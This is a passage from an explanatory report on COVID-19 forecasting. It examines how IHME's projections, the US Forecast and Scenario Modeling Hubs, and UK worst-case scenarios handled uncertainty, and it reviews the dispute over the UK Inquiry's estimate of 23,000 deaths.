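The best argument that different projections in April would have changed policy is what happened in March. Trump wanted to reopen by Easter, his advisers showed him alarming projections, and he changed his mind. Fauci said in April that the president had accepted both formal recommendations he and Birx had made for strong distancing, although other advisers worried about the side effects. If IHME had projected 130,000 deaths on 8 April, or had shown the upper end of its range much more prominently, Trump's advisers might have persuaded him to wait again.

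By mid-April, Trump had stronger reasons to reopen than IHME's projection of 60,000 deaths. Unemployment claims were soaring, polls showed his campaign losing support, and Republican governors were pressing him to end the lockdown. The Times concluded that his approach was a deliberate strategy and not just a misjudgment. He had wanted to reopen before IHME made that projection, so he cannot have got the idea from it, although it may have made reopening easier to defend.

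The White House also did its own modelling. According to a Washington Post account summarised by KFF Health News, Trump wanted data to justify reopening, and a small team under Hassett, who had no background in infectious diseases, built an econometric model to guide the response. The blog Balloon Juice reported that in early May officials said they were using a "cubic model" from the Council of Economic Advisers, and that the model was said to show deaths falling to zero by 15 May.

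A cubic is a curve of the form a + bt + ct² + dt³, where t is time and a, b, c and d are chosen to fit the data. After rising to a peak, it eventually either drops below zero or turns upwards again. A cubic can smooth noisy data on past deaths, but when it is extended into the future, its path depends on the algebra and not on the virus, a fault that IHME's bell curve shared in a milder form.

If IHME had published a more worrying range, an official looking for a hopeful projection could still have found one elsewhere. But in early April many other models projected more deaths and worse equipment shortages than IHME did, and state leaders kept preparing for those outcomes, according to a Post report summarised by KFF Health News. In May the Times obtained a CDC document that indicated about 3,000 deaths a day by summer. The White House said the document had not gone through the usual review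 and did not reflect the task force's modelling. With so many projections to choose from, the width of one model's interval probably mattered less than which model officials wanted to believe.

Governors made most of the decisions. Arizona, Texas and Alabama reopened before they had met the criteria in the federal guidelines, and later had some of the worst surges in new cases. Their governors had not waited for the required evidence from their own states, so a wider uncertainty interval in the projections for August probably would not have restrained them.

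IHME's revision of 4 May offers a rough test of whether its earlier projections misled policymakers. The institute more than doubled its April projection and raised the upper end of its interval to almost 243,000 deaths, which gave officials roughly the warning that critics say they should have had a month earlier. The Times reported that the White House did not fundamentally re-examine its course. In mid-May the task force still thought another resurgence unlikely before the autumn, and officials did not begin to accept that their assumptions had been wrong until early June.

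The test is imperfect because it came late. Some states were already reopening by 4 May, and closing a restaurant again is harder than keeping it closed for another month. A warning in the first week of April would have reached Trump before he staked his reputation on 60,000 deaths. It is uncertain whether he would have heeded it, but his response in May suggests that he would not have.

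## Combining models: better calibration and where it fails

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined the forecasts of many models into a single forecast, called an ensemble. For deaths over the next four weeks, the ensemble had much better calibrated intervals than most of its member models. Its intervals were least reliable when the epidemic changed direction.

### How the Hub combined forecasts

The CDC set up the Hub in early April 2020 with the Reich Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Teams from universities, companies and government agencies submitted weekly forecasts in a common format. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* that the Hub asked for unconditional forecasts, but that most models still relied on particular assumptions about policy and behaviour.

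Teams expressed each forecast of deaths as 23 quantiles, which are values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. The 95% interval, for example, runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile. For each quantile, the Hub combined all the teams' values, using the mean when it began publishing the ensemble in June 2020 and switching to the median in late July.

Suppose a state reported 1,000 cases last week, and three teams forecast the weekly number four weeks from now:

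| Forecast | 2.5% quantile | 50% quantile | 97.5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 450 | 1,000 | 2,100 |
| Model B | 600 | 900 | 1,900 |
| Model C | 350 | 400 | 450 |
| Ensemble using the median | 450 | 900 | 1,900 |
| Ensemble using the mean | 467 | 767 | 1,483 |

Model C is overconfident, but the other two models limit its effect on the median ensemble. If the state reports 1,700 cases, the outcome falls within the median ensemble's interval but above the mean ensemble's interval, because Model C lowers the upper end of the mean ensemble's interval by more than 500 cases.

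Taylor and Taylor (2022) compared these methods in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, using the Hub's data. For cumulative deaths, the median's 95% intervals scored 65% better than the mean's. For weekly deaths, the median was only about 7% better across all intervals. The best 95% intervals for weekly deaths came from giving more weight to models with good past scores, which improved on the mean by almost 12%.

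The median protects against a minority of bad forecasts. If two of the three models had been as overconfident as Model C, the ensemble would have been overconfident too.

Combining models also gives no protection against a mistake that all the models share. Suppose all three teams assume that people will keep their contacts as low as they are now, so cases will keep falling by about 10% a week. Their intervals for cases four weeks ahead are 400 to 1,050, 450 to 1,150, and 380 to 980, and the ensemble's is 400 to 1,050. Then the state reopens its restaurants and cases grow by 30% a week. After four weeks there are 1,000 × 1.3⁴, or about 2,860, far above every interval. An official could easily have mistaken the models' close agreement for evidence that they were right.

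Adding more models hardly helps in this situation. If each model's error has a standard deviation of σ and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error with a standard deviation of:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a correlation of 0.6, averaging three models reduces the error to 0.86σ, and averaging 28 reduces it to 0.78σ. No number of models can bring it below 0.77σ.

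### Deaths up to four weeks ahead

Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 models over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. These included the ensemble and a simple baseline, which predicted that each coming week would have as many deaths as the last one and set its intervals from past weekly changes. The table shows some results for forecasts one to four weeks ahead in the fifty states. The last column gives the weighted interval score relative to the baseline; lower is better.

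| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| Hub baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| IHME | 59% | 25% | 0.79 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% | 1.37 |

The individual models' 95% prediction intervals contained the actual outcome between 31% and 93% of the time, and most models were overconfident. The ensemble rarely made the best forecast for a given state and week, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. It was also the only model that beat the baseline in every location. That consistency is useful to a health department, which cannot know which model will do best next week.

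These results are for short-range forecasts. Errors were about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast all fifty states 20 weeks ahead, scores were 2.9 to 4 times as bad as their one-week scores, mainly because the models underestimated how far deaths might rise. IHME's March projection covered almost 19 weeks. The ensemble's record therefore does not show that combining models in March 2020 would have produced a well-calibrated interval for the August toll.

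Even at short range, the ensemble was less reliable during surges. In states with severe waves, Cramer and colleagues found that the models tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, they contained at least 95% but were very wide.

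### Cases at the turning points

Case forecasts could have given officials earlier warning than death forecasts, because people test positive weeks before they die, but they were much less reliable. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. Coverage of the 95% intervals was best between waves, when officials needed forecasts least. It fell below 50% as cases climbed in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. Forecasts were also poor when cases fell quickly.

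The CDC saw the problem as it happened, finding in November 2020 that the ensemble's one-week-ahead intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes across the states and territories. After the problem recurred in later surges, the agency stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, reported cases were outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

Deaths are easier to forecast than cases, partly because recent case counts indicate how many people will soon die. Cases had no early signal as clear, so many models in effect extended the recent trend. Lopez and colleagues found that models predicted an increase most often when cases were at their peak and about to fall.

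People's reactions to an epidemic make such trends unreliable. People stay at home and governors impose restrictions when hospitals fill up, and both relax when cases fall. Only three of the 26 models in the study included changes in distancing and similar behaviour during the forecast period. An ensemble of the others could combine many different equations and still depend on the assumption that behaviour would stay the same.

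Average coverage can hide this weakness. Suppose an epidemic is steady in 80% of weeks and changes direction in the other 20%. Suppose also that a model's 95% intervals contain 97% of outcomes in the steady weeks but only 60% in the others. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 90%, which is respectable. But in a week when the epidemic changes direction, a hospital that relies on the model faces a 40% chance that the outcome will fall outside the interval.

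If models were judged only at turning points, a team that predicted a surge every week would score well, because its false alarms would not count. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will seem to do badly if an evaluator picks out the weeks when something surprising happened. Cramer and colleagues therefore recommend judging models both overall and at critical moments. Selecting weeks in hindsight cannot fully explain the failure of the case forecasts, though, since the CDC detected the failure in real time and it recurred in one surge after another.

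*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reports that about two-thirds of the models forecast cases less accurately than assuming that cases would stay the same, and that no type of model, ensembles included, was consistently better across the waves. The study measured the percentage error of point estimates, so it provides little evidence about whether the forecast intervals were well calibrated.

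### Accurate models with dishonest intervals

A model can have good point estimates but bad intervals. Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) examined the two separately in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, which covers four-week-ahead forecasts of deaths during 2021. They compared 22 individual models on the same weeks in 49 states.

The test of the intervals used five quantiles from each forecast: 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. These divide the possible outcomes into six bands, which should contain 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the actual outcomes. The test gives the probability that a calibrated model would depart from these shares at least as much as the model did. Suppose that over 20 weeks deaths fall in the lowest band four times, in the highest band four times, and in each of the others three times. A calibrated model would produce a mismatch at least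 that large only about 3% of the time, so the test rejects the model at the usual 5% threshold.

Sixteen of the 22 models failed, judged by their median result across the states. The test assumes that each week's outcome is independent, but forecasting errors tend to persist from week to week, so it probably rejects models too often. Still, the failures were widespread, and Colonna and colleagues concluded that most modellers had substantially understated their uncertainty.

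Of the four models with the best point estimates, only one also ranked among the best for its uncertainty estimates. Two others, labeled V and K, ranked in the bottom third. The paper does not identify the models behind the letters, but the order of its list indicates that K was almost certainly IHME's. K was also by far the model the media mentioned most. In 2021, the best-known model in the country therefore seems to have had some of the most accurate point estimates and some of the least trustworthy intervals. IHME's 59% coverage in the evaluation by Cramer and colleagues is consistent with this.

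The CDC's ensemble did well in most states, but the test rejected it in 12 of the 49, when chance alone would account for two or three. Colonna and colleagues also built an ensemble that gave more weight to well-calibrated models, and the test did not reject it in any state. However, they calculated the weights from the same 2021 results they used to test it, which forecasters could not have had at the time.

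### Experts and the public

People also made overconfident forecasts. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports a survey of 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, and 2,086 members of the public. The survey began in April 2020, in the same week that IHME cut its US projection to about 60,000 deaths. Respondents predicted four numbers and gave, for each, a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The table shows how often those ranges contained it.

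| Prediction | Experts | Most numerate quarter of the public | All the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by the end of 2020 | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| UK infections by the end of 2020 | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections worldwide | 42% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections in the UK | 57% | 27% | 20% |

The experts were overconfident on every question, though much less so than the public. Their median prediction was 30,000 British deaths, compared with an official count of 75,346. The survey may underestimate experts' ability, because Recchia and colleagues recruited them through social media and wanted quick judgments. The answers are a fair guide to what an epidemiologist might have told a journalist by phone, but a poorer guide to what government advisers would have said after a week's work.

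*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises three comparisons of human and model forecasts, one on influenza in the United States and two on COVID-19, *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* and *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024). In all three, people tended to predict cases better than the models did, but in the two COVID-19 studies an ensemble of models predicted deaths better than an ensemble of people. This is likely because predicting deaths from recent cases is mostly calculation, while predicting cases requires guessing what people and governments will do next.

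*Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results from a more recent test. In November 2024, 114 public health officials and modellers had five minutes per question to predict Pennsylvania's coming influenza season. For the share of cases caused by the H3 type of the virus, the experts gave the actual result a 25% probability, compared with 6% from a simple statistical model. But hospital admissions peaked at 4,318, more than three times the highest peak of the previous three seasons, and the experts had given this a probability of only 5% and the model 7%. Two questions about one state are too few to establish whether people or models forecast better, but the results show that both can forecast an unusual season poorly.

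### Had forecasting failed?

In June 2020, when the Hub's ensemble was days old, the forecasting researchers Pierre Pinson and Spyros Makridakis arranged a debate about whether COVID-19 forecasting had failed. John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist, and Nassim Taleb, known for his work on rare and extreme events, published their opening statements on the same day, according to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020).

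In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) blamed the failure on poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and selective reporting, among other causes. One hospital's model, for example, predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. They worried most that exaggerated forecasts could keep harmful lockdowns in place. They wanted forecasters to publish full probability distributions, check them continually against results, and consider harm from restrictions as well as from the virus.

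Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argued in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that both the forecasters and their critics were asking the wrong question. A quantity is fat-tailed if rare extreme values are so large that they dominate the average. In one of their examples, 85% of the values are below the mean and half are below 13% of the mean, so the mean is a poor prediction of a typical outcome. They think pandemic death tolls are even more extreme. Their estimates imply a distribution with no finite mean, in which case the average death toll of past pandemics would not converge to a stable value, however many pandemics researchers included.

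Exponential growth also magnifies small errors in the growth rate. Suppose 100 people have been infected and the number will grow continuously for 60 days at either 3% or 7% a day, with equal probability. The total will be about 605 or 6,669, an average of roughly 3,640, but a forecaster who uses the average rate of 5% will predict about 2,010. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore widens the range of outcomes and raises the expected number of infections. Taleb and colleagues concluded that uncertainty is a reason to act early, when stopping an outbreak is still cheap.

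Ioannidis and colleagues replied that serious modellers never rely on a single number for such a skewed quantity. That is true of IHME, which published intervals, but not of the politicians who quoted its figure of 60,000. They also objected that the tail estimates came from 72 famous epidemics and left out countless small ones. This omission would badly distort an estimate of the typical epidemic, but would have less effect on an estimate of how the largest ones are distributed. Their objection about cost is stronger. A government advised to prepare for the worst still does not know whether to prepare for a one-in-a-thousand event or a one-in-a-million event, or how much to spend.

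The statistician Andrew Gelman observed in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020) that both sides distrusted the experts the media had endorsed. Taleb and colleagues quoted his view that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard", but thought even this was too optimistic, because a distribution based on past observations is likely to miss the extremes.

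The Hub's later results support parts of both arguments. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of weekly death counts, which is not a failure, so the title of Ioannidis and colleagues' paper is too sweeping. The ensemble also forecast distributions fairly well, but for a much narrower quantity than the size of a pandemic. A state's deaths over the next month depend largely on infections that have already happened, which limits how extreme the death count can be. Taleb's argument about growth rates applies better to the forecasts that went wrong, which were for cases during a surge and for deaths many weeks ahead.

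### Adding immunity and behaviour

*Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (Gibson, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to improve forecasts near the peak. An epidemic slows as fewer people remain susceptible, but many statistical models leave this out. The researchers correct such a forecast by multiplying each week's value by exp(−θ × T), where T is the total forecast up to and including that week and θ is estimated from earlier forecasting errors. If a model predicts 100, 200, 400 and 800 admissions in successive weeks and θ is 0.0005, the corrected forecast rises more slowly, with values of about 95, 172, 282 and 378.

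Gibson and colleagues found that the correction improved the Hub ensemble's forecasts for June 2021 to May 2023 by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% just before and during peaks. The correction would have been less useful in March 2020. In their simulated epidemic, it had no effect until the first wave began to slow, because the estimate of θ stayed at zero until then.

Hong, Das and colleagues (2026) add people's reactions to an SEIR model in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*. If x is the share of people who follow distancing advice, the rate of transmission is:

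β = β₀ × (1 − x)

Here β₀ is the rate when nobody follows the advice. The share x changes with the incentives. When infections are common, distancing is more worthwhile and x can rise, which slows the epidemic. As the danger passes, people stop distancing, and infections may climb again. The model can therefore produce repeated waves without anyone specifying in advance when behaviour will change.

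The researchers estimated the incentives from hospital data for Texas, California, Colorado and Arizona during the first year of the pandemic. Their short- to medium-term forecasts were more accurate than those of a standard seasonal SEIR model that left out behaviour, but the Hub's ensemble would have been a harder benchmark to beat. In tests on simulated epidemics, small errors in the estimated incentives sometimes made the central forecast miss later peaks, although the 95% bands still covered the true course.

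Few other models of this kind have been tested even that much. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 review of COVID-19 models in which behaviour responds to the epidemic, where 68% of the studies fitted their models to real data but only 25% compared forecasts with what happened. Early in an outbreak, there may also be too little data to tell one theory of behaviour from another. Two models can fit the same past data equally well but make different predictions about whether another wave will come.

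## Scenarios in place of a single projection

IHME's projection of 60,000 deaths assumed that the country would keep to strict distancing. IHME gave no second figure for officials who doubted that it would. Modellers can avoid this problem by publishing projections for several scenarios side by side and stating the assumptions behind each.

### How modellers build a scenario set

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub does this on a large scale. It started in December 2020, eight months after the Forecast Hub, and looks months ahead instead of weeks. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, describe the procedure. In each round, the organisers ask health officials what they need to know, and then choose two drivers of the epidemic that are uncertain or that a government can change. According to *Redefining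 pandemic preparedness*, they normally choose from vaccination, distancing and similar measures, new variants, and waning immunity. They set two levels for each driver and cross them, which gives four scenarios. For example:

| | Vaccination reaches 70% | Vaccination reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| New variant spreads slightly faster | Scenario A | Scenario B |
| New variant spreads much faster | Scenario C | Scenario D |

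Comparing A with B, and C with D, shows whether extra vaccination matters more when the variant spreads fast. With four scenarios, there is also no middle one for readers to mistake for the forecast.

Between four and nine teams then run their own models on every scenario. Each team submits 23 quantiles, as in the Forecast Hub, for each week up to a year ahead, so every scenario has its own 95% interval.

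The Forecast Hub combines its models' quantiles, whereas the Scenario Hub averages its models' probabilities. Suppose one model projects 1,000 hospital admissions in a week, with a 95% interval of 900 to 1,100, and another projects 3,000, with an interval of 2,700 to 3,300. Combining their quantiles gives 2,000, with an interval of 1,800 to 2,200, a range that is unlikely under either model. For any number of admissions, the Scenario Hub instead averages the two models' probabilities of an outcome below that number. If both models' errors follow a normal distribution, the combined interval runs from about 920 to 3,250. This method, called a linear opinion pool, makes sense when the models represent rival theories, one of which may be right. From its fourth round, the Scenario Hub left out the highest and lowest probabilities at each point before averaging, which makes the intervals somewhat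 narrower.

### Three scenarios for April 2020

In April 2020, IHME could have used a much simpler method to show several levels of compliance. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2025) advises health departments that even a crude best and worst case can be extremely helpful. It illustrates scenarios for Michigan by raising and lowering the transmission rate by 25%.

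The example below applies the same idea to the national projection. It starts from IHME's March estimate of the peak, 2,300 deaths a day on 15 April, and assumes that half of the March total, about 40,600 people, had died by then. After the peak, daily deaths change by a factor of R, the reproduction number, every five days. If d people are dying each day at the start of a period of T days, the number of deaths in that period is:

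deaths = d × (R^(T/5) − 1) / (ln R / 5)

Suppose that R is 0.8 in the first scenario, where states keep their orders but people only partly obey them. In the second, nearly everyone obeys the orders, and R is 25% lower, at 0.6. In the third, states lift their orders on 15 May, R rises from 0.8 to 1.2, and deaths begin to respond three weeks later. The ranges show the results if R is 0.05 higher or lower throughout, so they are not 95% intervals.

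| Scenario | Deaths by 4 August | Deaths a day on 4 August |
|---|---|---|
| Orders kept and widely obeyed | 63,000 (60,000 to 67,000) | Fewer than 1 |
| Orders kept but partly obeyed | 92,000 (80,000 to 109,000) | 16 (4 to 62) |
| Orders lifted in mid-May | 138,000 (97,000 to 231,000) | 2,100 (650 to 6,400) |

The reported toll on 4 August was 156,668, and about 1,000 people a day were dying. Only the range for lifted orders contains both figures. Anyone building the example now knows that deaths rose again in the summer, so the match isn't evidence of foresight. But an R of 1.2 would have been a defensible choice in April. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimates that R in England was 2.8 before any restrictions, so 1.2 still implies that people were much more careful than before the pandemic.

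An official who wanted to quote 63,000 deaths from this table would have had to ignore the two larger numbers below it. Some would have done so anyway, but a governor could have seen that lifting the orders might lead to tens of thousands more deaths, and a hospital manager could have seen that having few COVID-19 patients in August depended on what governors did in May. The last row has by far the widest range because small differences in R compound for longer when the epidemic is growing again.

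### IHME's scenarios for the winter

IHME adopted scenarios itself once it had a transmission model. In October 2020, Reiner, Barber and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*, projected total deaths up to 28 February 2021 under three main scenarios:

| Scenario | Point estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| States go on easing mandates, whatever happens | 1,053,206 | 759,693 to 1,452,397 |
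| States reimpose mandates for six weeks when daily deaths pass 8 per million | 511,373 | 469,578 to 578,347 |
| The same, and 95% of people wear masks in public | 381,798 | 336,479 to 421,953 |

None of the three intervals overlaps another, so what states and people did mattered more than the uncertainty IHME had calculated within each scenario. Reporting the interval for only one scenario would have hidden this.

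IHME also published intervals for the differences between scenarios, which are more useful for choosing a policy. It estimated that near-universal mask use would save 129,574 lives compared with mandates alone, with an interval of 85,284 to 170,867. Subtracting the opposite ends of the two scenarios' intervals would give a much wider range, from about 48,000 to 242,000. The direct comparison is more precise because many errors affect both scenarios. If the virus is deadlier than assumed, for example, deaths will be higher with or without masks.

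IHME called the scenario with reimposed mandates its "plausible reference" and the one with continued easing a worst case. To construct the reference scenario, it had to predict when governors would reimpose mandates. It set the threshold at 8 deaths per million, the 90th percentile of the death rates at which states had imposed their first mandates. IHME chose the 90th percentile instead of the median because it expected governors to be more reluctant the second time.

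Johns Hopkins had counted about 513,000 deaths by the end of February, almost exactly the reference estimate. The match was partly luck, because the scenario's assumptions did not hold across the country. Florida and Texas, among others, never went back to stay-at-home orders.

The intervals within each scenario still left out structural uncertainty. IHME assumed that COVID-19 would follow the seasonal pattern of pneumonia, although nobody had yet observed the virus for a full year. In the reference scenario, about 312,000 more people would die between late September and the end of February. When the researchers removed the seasonal effect from the model, the projection fell to 101,615 deaths, far below the bottom of the reference interval. They reported this test in the paper, but a reader who looked only at the three scenarios would not have known how much the projections depended on the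 assumption about seasonality.

### Judging projections whose assumptions never exactly come true

Howerton and colleagues judged the Scenario Hub's assumptions and models separately for the 14 rounds it published between February 2021 and November 2022.

The researchers first checked the Hub's assumptions against what happened. For example, scenarios that assumed 70% and 80% vaccination bracketed the truth if the actual figure was 76%. The 14 rounds allowed for 28 such pairs of assumptions. The researchers could check 19 against later data, and 14 of those bracketed the truth. This is a good result, but the standard was lenient in places. Where a scenario specified vaccination week by week, bracketing the truth in half the weeks counted as success, and one round passed with 54% of weeks bracketed. Modellers can also bracket almost anything by setting the two levels far enough apart.

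The researchers could not check any of the distancing scenarios because they found no sufficiently detailed data on compliance. The Hub's record therefore provides little evidence about whether modellers can choose realistic compliance levels, which was the main difficulty in the IHME case.

New variants were the biggest problem. In half of the rounds, a variant that the scenarios did not account for became dominant, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. When Omicron emerged, the Hub cancelled a round it had not yet released.

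To judge the models, Howerton and colleagues first discarded every week after an unanticipated variant had become dominant. Among the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario whose assumptions had turned out closest to reality, or two scenarios if the data could not separate them. This left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week. They then calculated how often the 95% intervals contained the reported numbers:

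| Outcome | Combined projection | Median individual model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% |

The individual models were badly overconfident even when their assumptions were nearly right. Combining them roughly doubled coverage, though it remained well short of 95%. The projections would probably have been less reliable for a health department than these figures suggest, because it could not know in advance which scenario would prove closest. Even the closest scenario may have been some way from the truth, so the remaining errors may not all come from the models. In 43% of Howerton and colleagues' comparisons, the scenarios they had selected as closest did not perform best, so some projections were apparently accurate despite less accurate assumptions.

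The combined projection scored 39% to 58% better than assuming that cases, admissions and deaths would stay at their current levels. It scored worse than the Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead forecasts, but those used much more recent data. Like the Forecast Hub, it had difficulty with surges. It identified only 24% of the periods in which numbers rose, although it seldom projected a fall when a rise was coming.

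The projections for the Delta wave were the worst. The scenarios had assumed a range that included how easily Delta actually spread, but vaccine protection faded faster than the modellers expected, and people changed their behaviour after a quiet early summer. Even so, the projections were useful as a warning that cases would probably rise again. The projections for the first Omicron wave were among the best. Early data from South Africa helped the modellers choose ranges that included both how easily the variant spread and how severe it was.

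Scenarios also take time to produce. The Hub took five weeks on average from setting the assumptions to publishing the results, and by then some assumptions were already out of date. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared software that should make it faster to set up a hub in the next emergency. The paper also cites a survey in which 45 of 50 American states and territories expected predictive models to be useful.

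### Britain's worst cases

On 31 October 2020, as Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a second lockdown for England on television, his scientific advisers showed a chart of possible winter deaths. The highest of its four curves rose above 4,000 deaths a day, roughly four times the peak of the first wave.

The curves came from four groups of modellers who were helping the government plan for winter and preparing a new "reasonable worst case", the British contingency-planning term for a course of events that is severe but still plausible. *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of a technical report for future government advisers, reports that many news outlets concentrated on the most pessimistic of the four. *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work* (2025), Olofsson's study of the Swedish debate, makes the related point that epidemic graphs can make a pandemic look like a simple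 and urgent story once people have removed the assumptions and uncertainties.

Deaths across the UK peaked below 2,000 a day that winter. The modellers had assumed no new restrictions and the government imposed several, so this does not refute the highest curve. But the curve was about three weeks old when the advisers showed it, and deaths by the end of October were far below what it projected for that date. The advisers could have checked this before the broadcast, and no lockdown could explain the gap. Within days, the UK's statistics regulator complained that the government was not publishing the data behind such figures promptly enough.

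In February 2020, ministers treated a worst case as too remote to require action. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in her statement *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* that all four UK governments knew of a reasonable worst case in which up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. They still failed to act with urgency. Neither that scenario nor the one that much of the press treated as a forecast in October came with a probability.

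The Omicron scenarios of December 2021 are a fairer test, because the government kept its policy much as the modellers had assumed. A team at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine projected between about 25,000 and 75,000 deaths in England from December to the end of April if ministers added no restrictions to those already announced, and ministers added none. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* puts deaths in the whole UK from November 2021 to June 2022 at more than 30,000. England has about 84% of the UK's population, which suggests roughly 25,000 deaths there. Because that count covers a longer period than the scenarios did, the outcome was close to the bottom of the projected range or below it.

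The team had varied how well Omicron evaded immunity and how well boosters worked, but assumed that it was as severe as the Delta variant, and it proved less severe. *Chapter 5* explains that nobody could tell at the time whether the apparently milder illness in South Africa would also occur in Britain, where the population was older and had a different history of infection and vaccination. This uncertainty was a good reason not to assume that Omicron was mild, but also to make severity one of the drivers, as the American Hub did.

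Graham Medley, who co-chaired the government's modelling group, defended the choice of scenarios in a Twitter exchange with the journalist Fraser Nelson. He said that modellers generally model what officials ask for, and that officials are mainly interested in situations that require a decision. This is a sensible use of scarce time, since a mild wave would have needed no new policy. But if modellers leave out mild scenarios, readers will mistake the lowest remaining one for the best case. The publication should at least state that milder outcomes are possible.

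### The Inquiry and its 23,000 deaths

In November 2025 the Inquiry published its second volume, Hallett's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), on how the four governments had made their decisions. It contains ten lessons for future emergencies. According to a summary reposted by the local blog East Devon Watch as *Covid Inquiry* (2025), one lesson is that planning "must anticipate multiple scenarios", before and during an emergency, and consider the short and long term together. Officials can respond faster when they have considered more possibilities in advance. The Inquiry had already urged governments to stop relying on a single worst case for each risk in its *Module 1 report*, which lists the UK's reasonable worst cases from 2014, 2016 and 2019.

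But the Inquiry gave a single estimate when it presented its own modelled evidence. Its executive summary said modelling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the real one, would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Hallett repeated both figures in her statement, but with the milder phrase "the evidence suggests". *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025), a report for civil servants, repeated the 23,000 figure without an uncertainty interval, as the Inquiry's own short summary had.

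The figure comes from the study by Knock and colleagues, who had published three scenarios with intervals:

| Start of lockdown | Deaths in England by 1 July 2020 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Subtracting the ends of the first interval from 48,600 gives between 10,200 and 32,700 lives saved, a 21% to 67% reduction in deaths. The table also shows the effect of delay, which the single number leaves out. Locking down a week late would have led to about 84,000 more deaths, over three times the number of lives that locking down a week early would have saved.

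*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses a different model and reports that acting a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 deaths by 1 June. That is above the upper end of the range from Knock and colleagues, even though the estimate covers a month less. Their range leaves out this structural uncertainty, which comes from the choice of model.

In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the Inquiry about the figure. In the letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, the regulator's director general, Ed Humpherson, objected that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the certainty. He also found that the Inquiry had wrongly presented the estimate as the effect of moving the lockdown alone. Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, had confirmed that it was for bringing forward both the lockdown and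 the voluntary measures of 16 March by a week. If the voluntary measures were already slowing the epidemic in the week before the lockdown, moving only the lockdown would have saved fewer lives.

The Inquiry's secretary replied the same day in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Connah, 2026), accepting that "established" was too definitive. He pointed out that the main report used "estimated" and "could have", that the paper by Knock and colleagues had not made its scenario clear, and that the Inquiry's conclusion rested on all of its evidence, not one model. This is a reasonable defence of the conclusion, since even the lower end of the interval implies that about 10,000 people would have lived, though with the earlier package of measures and not the lockdown alone. It is a weaker defence of the summary, because far more people read a summary than an 800-page report. The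 Inquiry has since tightened its checks on statistics in such documents.

The UK Government (2026) responded to the report on 25 March. It focused on the Inquiry's 19 formal recommendations, which do not include planning with multiple scenarios, and passed the other findings to its policy teams. It has drafted an operational plan for each catastrophic risk, but these plans mainly set out who decides and how. It agreed that openness in publishing technical advice was important but reserved the right to withhold material that could have "unintended or harmful outcomes". Officials who remember the chart of October 2020 might use that exception to keep a frightening scenario private. Outside experts could not then notice if it was out of date.

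### The Bank of England's fan charts

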